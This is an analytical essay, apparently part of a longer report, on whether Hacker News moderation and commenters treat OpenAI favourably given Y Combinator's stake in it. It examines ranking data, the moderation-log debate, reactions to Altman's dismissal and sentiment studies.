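People have tried to work out HN's hidden adjustments for years. *How ranking works* (2013) calculated scores for the top stories one November morning and found that three of the top ten ranked lower than their scores implied. A story about the New York Times's support for a trade agreement scored 1.649 but ranked below one that scored 1.407. Such a gap isn't always a penalty, because HN recalculated most stories only occasionally at the time, and a story getting no votes could sit in the wrong place for many minutes.

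In 2017, DeVault's software recorded the front page every five minutes and the top 500 stories every half hour, then compared the stories' actual ranks with those the published formula would give. He often saw a story's title change as its rank suddenly dropped, a strong sign that a moderator had acted. He also found two stories that moderators seemed to have raised. DeVault judged most of the moderators' actions harmless, but called moderation a "black box."

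Later data have similar gaps. One tracker lists stories that leave the front page, but its author warns that the software can't identify duplicates, which moderators have good reason to remove. Trendshift's *AI prompts* reproduces the description containing this warning. None of these projects compares OpenAI stories with stories about its competitors, the comparison that would matter most here.

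In *The Mysterious Forces Steering Views on Hacker News*, the blogger Marius (2025) used traffic to his own site to argue that HN protects YC's friends. One of his posts criticized the messaging company Element and fell from the top of the front page to the fourth page within minutes. Element's link to YC was remote, through Protocol Labs, which YC had funded and which later led an investment round in Element. Another post, about a prominent technologist's project, was labeled "flagged" and disappeared, then came back hours later. His data do show abrupt falls, but the label normally means that users flagged the story, and moderators may have restored it. By then it would have been too old to climb back.

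Vote totals make a blanket ban on anti-OpenAI stories very unlikely. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* counts 59 OpenAI posts with at least 500 points since 2022. OpenAI's page on how to delete an account got 1,927 points in February 2026, more than the release of GPT-5.5 got in April. A hidden story could hardly collect that many votes. Smaller interventions, such as moving a story from third place to twelfth, would be much harder to see.

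Moderators could also favor a company by leaving users' flags in place. In February 2025, users repeatedly flagged stories about Elon Musk's work for the US government, and dang said the moderators had switched off the flags on quite a few. He listed 23 recent threads with a total of over 13,000 comments. One user objected that most people never saw those stories on the front page, and another pointed out that moderators were left choosing which ones to rescue. If they rescued fewer stories critical of OpenAI than stories critical of other companies, they could favor OpenAI without downweighting any stories.

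Critics want a public log because YC pays the moderators, who vouch for their own fairness. One user in the 2024 thread summed up the moderators' defense as a company investigating itself and finding nothing wrong. DeVault had already suggested a low-effort version, in which moderators would pick a reason from a menu and software would publish it.

The moderators have resisted publishing a moderation log for years. In 2020 dang feared that a log would multiply complaints, and said that writing explanations was already the most draining part of the job. In February 2024 he argued that a log can't create trust where none exists, and would only "generate more data for distrust to work with." Users can ask about any decision instead. That helps someone who already suspects a particular story, but it can't reveal a pattern across hundreds of stories that nobody thought to ask about.

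The moderators' better argument is that manipulating stories would hurt YC itself. In the 2024 thread, dang accepted a duty to protect YC, but said HN is valuable to YC only because its users trust it, so hiding one bad story would be a "super dumb tradeoff." HN's team added in the May 2026 thread that HN couldn't attract the best programmers while secretly pushing a commercial agenda. This is a good reason to doubt that moderators would crudely bury or boost OpenAI stories, because users notice when a popular post vanishes. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would make small adjustments, which users are unlikely to notice. A moderation log limited to stories about YC and OpenAI would address that concern and take far less work than the full log that dang opposes.

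## How commenters interpret OpenAI news in light of these ties

HN users have argued about OpenAI since the day it launched. Headlines that day mentioned YC, but YC's investment in OpenAI didn't become widely known until late 2023 at the earliest. Users in the early threads therefore knew about Altman's jobs at YC and OpenAI but not about YC's stake, which later became the main subject of the argument.

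### The launch and the for-profit subsidiary

Stories about OpenAI took the top two places on HN's front page for December 11, 2015. *HN Time Capsule* (Karpathy, 2025), a collection of front pages from ten years earlier, lists "Introducing OpenAI" first, with 1,107 points and 376 comments. "How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers from Taking Over" was second, with 344 points and 171 comments. Musk had asked for a lab that didn't sound like a YC subsidiary, but this headline named YC alongside him.

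The scores measure attention, which could have several explanations. Musk was famous, the announced budget was $1 billion, and HN's readers were interested in AI. HN's lead moderator had also started reporting to Altman ten weeks earlier. At least one commenter used the launch to ask whether "AI for everyone" would be a good thing, a question about the technology rather than the forum's ownership.

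When OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, much of the criticism was about money. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI said it would focus on new technology rather than commercial products for the time being, but some people thought the 100-fold cap on investors' returns was so high that the structure was "limited" in name only. The article also connected the announcement with Altman's departure from YC days earlier, though it wrongly said he had stepped down as chairman, when he had stepped down as president.

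TechCrunch illustrated the cap with a $10 million investment, which by coincidence is the amount Graham later said YC had invested. People debating the cap in 2019 probably didn't know it might apply to YC, so they had little reason to raise the conflict of interest that users raise now.

TechCrunch's article also gives some support to Graham's account of why Altman left YC. That account can be true only if YC's founders knew about the for-profit plan before the public did. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told TechCrunch that OpenAI had been discussing the plan with "everyone involved for more than a year."

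Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, was more sympathetic to the structure. Irpan argued that if you think AGI might arrive soon, it makes sense to raise a lot of money and give investors a reason to provide it. A lab backed by Musk and the head of YC was always going to attract people who believed that. On this reading, Altman's YC job matters because of the kind of people it drew to OpenAI, not because of a financial tie.

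HN users were still arguing about OpenAI's structure in 2024, when jspann posted *OpenAI to become for-profit company*, which got 1,346 points. throwup238 complained that nobody in the thread seemed to understand nonprofits, and compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose nonprofit owns a taxpaying company. The comparison is fair on legal form, but OpenAI's company, unlike Mozilla's, has outside shareholders, including YC.

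### Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. The Hacker News thread drew so many readers that a moderator asked people to open it in a private browsing window, because the site's single-core server process couldn't keep up. Much of the argument was about OpenAI's purpose. One user thought the board had finally lost patience with a company that called itself open but wasn't. Another compared the board's supporters to Greenpeace running the nuclear industry.

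Within days, the story of Altman's firing was the third most upvoted in HN's history. The user soneca asked in *Why is OpenAI firing Sam Altman such a big deal?* why it had passed the announcement of Steve Jobs's death, which was now fourth.

Of the 44 replies in a copy of soneca's thread, five attribute the votes to Altman's standing at YC or among HN's users. smokel pointed out that Altman had been president of the company behind HN. abetusk called HN the "water cooler" of the startup world and Altman's dismissal its office gossip. abetusk also guessed that most users with over 10,000 karma have some affiliation with YC, but offered no data. In a sixth reply, civilitty mentioned Altman's YC job but said that ChatGPT and a love of drama mattered more.

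About a dozen replies pointed to the surprise, the board's harsh wording or the lack of an explanation. DavidSJ's reply, which soneca accepted, mentioned the surprise and the wording, and added that the news came out during market hours, blindsiding OpenAI's partners. Four other replies mentioned people who depended on OpenAI's products. One of these commenters feared that OpenAI would cut off developers' access to its models, and another mentioned people who had built custom versions of ChatGPT and hoped to sell them.

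A user called crazygringo then tested soneca's premise. HN had grown a great deal since 2011, so a vote total from that year isn't comparable with one from 2023. crazygringo divided the average votes for a front-page story in the week of the dismissal by the average in the week Jobs died, and multiplied Jobs's total by the result:

$$4{,}338 \times \frac{145.54}{62.68} \approx 10{,}073$$

| Story | Votes | Average front-page story that week | Multiple of the average | Votes at 2023 levels |
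|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs's death, October 2011 | 4,338 | 62.68 | 69 | 10,073 |
| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | 5,341 | 145.54 | 37 | 5,341 |

After the adjustment, Jobs's death comes out nearly twice as big. The method assumes that scores for the biggest stories rise in proportion to the average score, which may be wrong. Each user can vote for a story only once, so if the average rose partly because existing users voted on more stories, 2.32 is too high a factor for a story that nearly everyone would have upvoted anyway. But Jobs's death stays ahead as long as the real factor is above 1.23, and HN very likely grew by more than that in twelve years.

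A smaller problem is that the dismissal was recent news and may still have been collecting votes. Another is that each weekly average includes the big story itself and its many follow-ups, so a big event raises the average it is compared with.

More importantly, the calculation doesn't explain why the dismissal ranked above almost everything else ever posted. That was soneca's question, and soneca added that Jobs was only a reference point. Answering it would require adjusting every top story for inflation, including recent ones that inflation hardly affects.

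We also can't tell from the comparison what Altman's YC past contributed. The story about Jobs's death got more votes even though he never ran YC, so a story can attract enormous numbers of votes without that tie, but the tie could still have added some to Altman's total. The ideal comparison would be a sudden, unexplained dismissal of an equally prominent chief executive with no link to YC. A user called 542458 imagined something close, saying that if Apple had abruptly fired Jobs at its height and publicly accused him of lying, the news would have been bigger than his death. That seems right, since most of the thread's other answers would also apply to any such chief executive.

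### The New Yorker investigation

The April 2026 thread on The New Yorker's investigation of Altman reached 916 comments, and Ronan Farrow took questions in it. Several users discussed the passage about YC's partners complaining to Graham. One found it believable because Graham has often credited Livingston with judging founders' characters. Another claimed to see traces of the partners' frustration in YC's own videos whenever Altman came up. These users were fitting the article to impressions they already had, and had no new information about how Altman left.

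Opinion in the thread was mostly hostile to Altman, but one reader came away liking him "a lot more," seeing him as someone making hard choices under pressure. Another thought journalists should spend less time on Altman and look harder at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

Someone also complained about the article's position on HN, because a story about how eels reproduce had six times the points. The thread later got hundreds of comments, so the early gap in points poorly predicted how much attention the article would get.

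### Four readings of YC's stake

In early May 2026, Hacker News users discussed a post by Gruber (2026) that put YC's stake in OpenAI at about 0.6%. After three hours, the thread had 116 points but only two comments. Users then argued over what the stake explains.

Some commenters agreed with Gruber that the financial tie to OpenAI compromises Graham's defense of Altman. One called it "absolutely material" and was surprised that Graham hadn't disclosed it. The first commenter in the thread had already argued that the bias was smaller than it looked, because Livingston's personal stake was "at most 0.1% or less" and Graham's was zero. Other users calculated that 0.1% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation is $852 million.

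The commenter gave no source for that ceiling, and it is probably far too high. On ordinary venture-fund terms, all of YC's partners together would share about $1 billion of the gain, so Livingston's share alone is unlikely to be $852 million. Dividing the stake between Livingston and Graham makes little difference, since they are married.

The timing is a better argument in Graham's favor. He was praising Altman extravagantly in 2008 and chose him to run YC in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Money from OpenAI can't have created that opinion, though it could make him slower to revise it. He also has a non-financial reason to defend Altman, since finding Altman dishonest would reflect badly on his own choice of successor.

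Graham's word seems to persuade few of Altman's critics on HN. In another thread that May, about Republican officials' scrutiny of Altman's investments, a defender wrote that Graham "still says he likes and trusts him." That claim goes further than the carefully limited replies Gruber had examined. A critic answered that Graham was just another rich man with a big platform, and quoted the "lying to us" remark that Graham disputes.

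Keenable's *On Hacker News, admiration for Paul Graham turned to criticism* (2026) suggests that this distrust is older than the argument over the stake. Across 185 posts and comments about Graham, each labeled on a scale from −2 to +2, the average fell from +0.22 in 2010–2015 to about −0.3 after 2016. The sample came from searches and is small for sixteen years, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the numbers.

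HN's own team, by contrast, found it surprising that YC owned so little of OpenAI. They argued that OpenAI had relied on YC's credibility to get started, that its first employees had joined through YC Research, and that YC would have to divide the stake among its fund's many investors. The history is broadly accurate, but the small stake isn't really surprising, since YC's early help earned it no shares and OpenAI's many funding rounds have diluted the interest it bought later. The people making this argument also work for YC, which is relevant to their description of billions of dollars as "not a huge outcome."

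A third group saw YC's financial interest as one reason for the amount of AI news on HN. One user listed three reasons: investors expected an industrial revolution, the technology was interesting, and YC had "a financial stake in spreading the news." Another added that YC would have this incentive even without OpenAI, because it owns parts of so many AI startups. This second argument is more convincing because YC openly uses HN to advertise its startups' jobs and launches. An audience excited about AI is therefore valuable to YC, whichever company makes the best model.

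YC may not be the source of the excitement. One user described HN as "65% AI doomscrolling," but on a front page that carried Gruber's post, only seven of the 30 stories were plainly about AI. A single page proves little, and users who open every AI thread will see more AI stories. Zach Perkel's 2025 study is more useful because it covers 24,910 top HN posts going back to 2019, which an OpenAI model classified. According to FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?*, AI posts took off after GPT-4 appeared in early 2023. YC had probably held its stake for years by then, so the timing fits the arrival of a much better product rather than a decision by YC to promote its investment.

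This supports the fourth reading, that people on HN discuss AI because they use it. Several users said so in the May thread. One was building things that would once have required raising a lot of money, and another said that the whole internet was talking about AI. Infegy, which sells social-media analysis, found that OpenAI dominated social media conversation about the main AI providers from 2023 to mid-2025. A forum for programmers would have been full of AI news in those years whoever owned it, though YC does benefit from the interest.

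A tie to YC doesn't guarantee attention either. *Sam Altman is giving OpenAI tokens in exchange for equity*, submitted by ageofattention, was about OpenAI's offer to YC startups and had five points and three comments after seven hours. It's hard to think of a story that connects Altman, OpenAI and YC more directly. Another submission of the news may have done better, but this one got no visible help from the YC tie. Two of the three comments were critical or suspicious, and one asked whether owning part of a startup would make it easier for OpenAI to copy its product.

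### Hostility to OpenAI

HN discussion of OpenAI can be hostile, which is odd if the site exists partly to promote YC's investments. In September 2025, manveerc (2025) posted *OpenAI Grove*, about OpenAI's new program for would-be founders, including "pre-idea individuals" who don't yet know what they want to build. A user called atleastoptimal observed that nearly every top-level comment was negative, and asked why a forum run by OpenAI's "pseudo-parent" was so biased against it.

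Most people who replied rejected the idea that HN's users owe YC anything. One user, ncallaway, had posted for over a decade despite disliking the whole venture capital industry, including YC. Others criticized OpenAI itself for its closed models despite its name, its use of copyrighted work, and Altman's support for regulation that they thought would shut out smaller competitors. Some worried about their jobs. chrishare noted that Meta and Anthropic attracted less criticism, which suggests that the criticism of OpenAI isn't only due to a general dislike of AI.

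Some commenters treated Altman's YC history as a reason to distrust him. After minimaxir joked in the same *OpenAI Grove* thread that "Sam clearly misses Y Combinator," another user asked whether anyone had found out why he left. Elsewhere in the thread, MegaButts wrote that YC had fired Altman. When tptacek denied it, MegaButts cited what several YC alumni had said privately, but conceded that being asked to resign "isn't technically being fired."

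The abuse shows that HN doesn't systematically remove criticism of OpenAI from its comments. It is weaker evidence about how stories rank, since moderators could lower a critical story while leaving the comments alone. One user, wltr, argued similarly that without a public moderation log, nobody could stop HN from removing things it disliked.

In the May 2026 thread about the scrutiny of Altman's investments, one user thought the negativity toward OpenAI on HN and elsewhere looked like a coordinated campaign, and suspected Musk, citing his motive and his threat to make OpenAI's leaders hated. This evidence, like the evidence for the opposite theory that YC favors OpenAI, doesn't show that anyone manipulated HN. According to Infegy, sentiment toward OpenAI across social media turned sharply negative in late 2024, largely because of controversies over copyright, so the negativity was not unique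 to HN.

### What studies of opinion on HN measure

A few vivid comments can't show what most HN users think. Many people read and vote without ever commenting, and HN doesn't display comments' scores, so readers can't tell how much support a remark had. A thread about YC's stake also attracts people who already care about it. The time of posting matters too, and fragmede warned in the Grove thread that people posting on a Saturday morning in California were not a random sample.

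HN also leans negative in general, so a mostly hostile thread about OpenAI may partly reflect the site's usual tone. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach found that negative posts averaged 35.6 points, compared with 28 for all posts. Six sentiment models agreed that the sample leaned negative.

Perkel found that 52% of AI posts were positive overall, but opinion was getting worse. Gizmodo (2025) reports that the negative share of top AI posts rose from 27% in the first quarter of 2025 to 36% in the second and 42% in the third, the highest since ChatGPT's release. Comparing that 42% with Dubach's 65% doesn't show that HN likes AI better than other topics, because the two studies used different samples and labeled posts differently. The rise within Perkel's own data is more reliable than that comparison, and it counts against the view that HN filters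 out bad news about AI.

None of this research covers OpenAI alone. Perkel measured posts about AI, which include posts about OpenAI's competitors. In May 2026, yunusabd built an automated survey of which coding models HN users prefer, *State of the Art of Coding Models, According to Hacker News Commenters*, but someone can prefer a company's model and still distrust its chief executive. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (2025) examined how HN users received AI projects hosted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks HN users' opinions of OpenAI against their opinions of Anthropic or Google, or that checks whether users who mention YC judge OpenAI differently.

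Some data for studying how commenters interpret OpenAI news is available. Anaconda, a software company, used a language model to score every HN post from January 2020 to June 2023 that had more than five comments, along with the comments, and released the results. The data covers ChatGPT's release but ends five months before Altman's dismissal.
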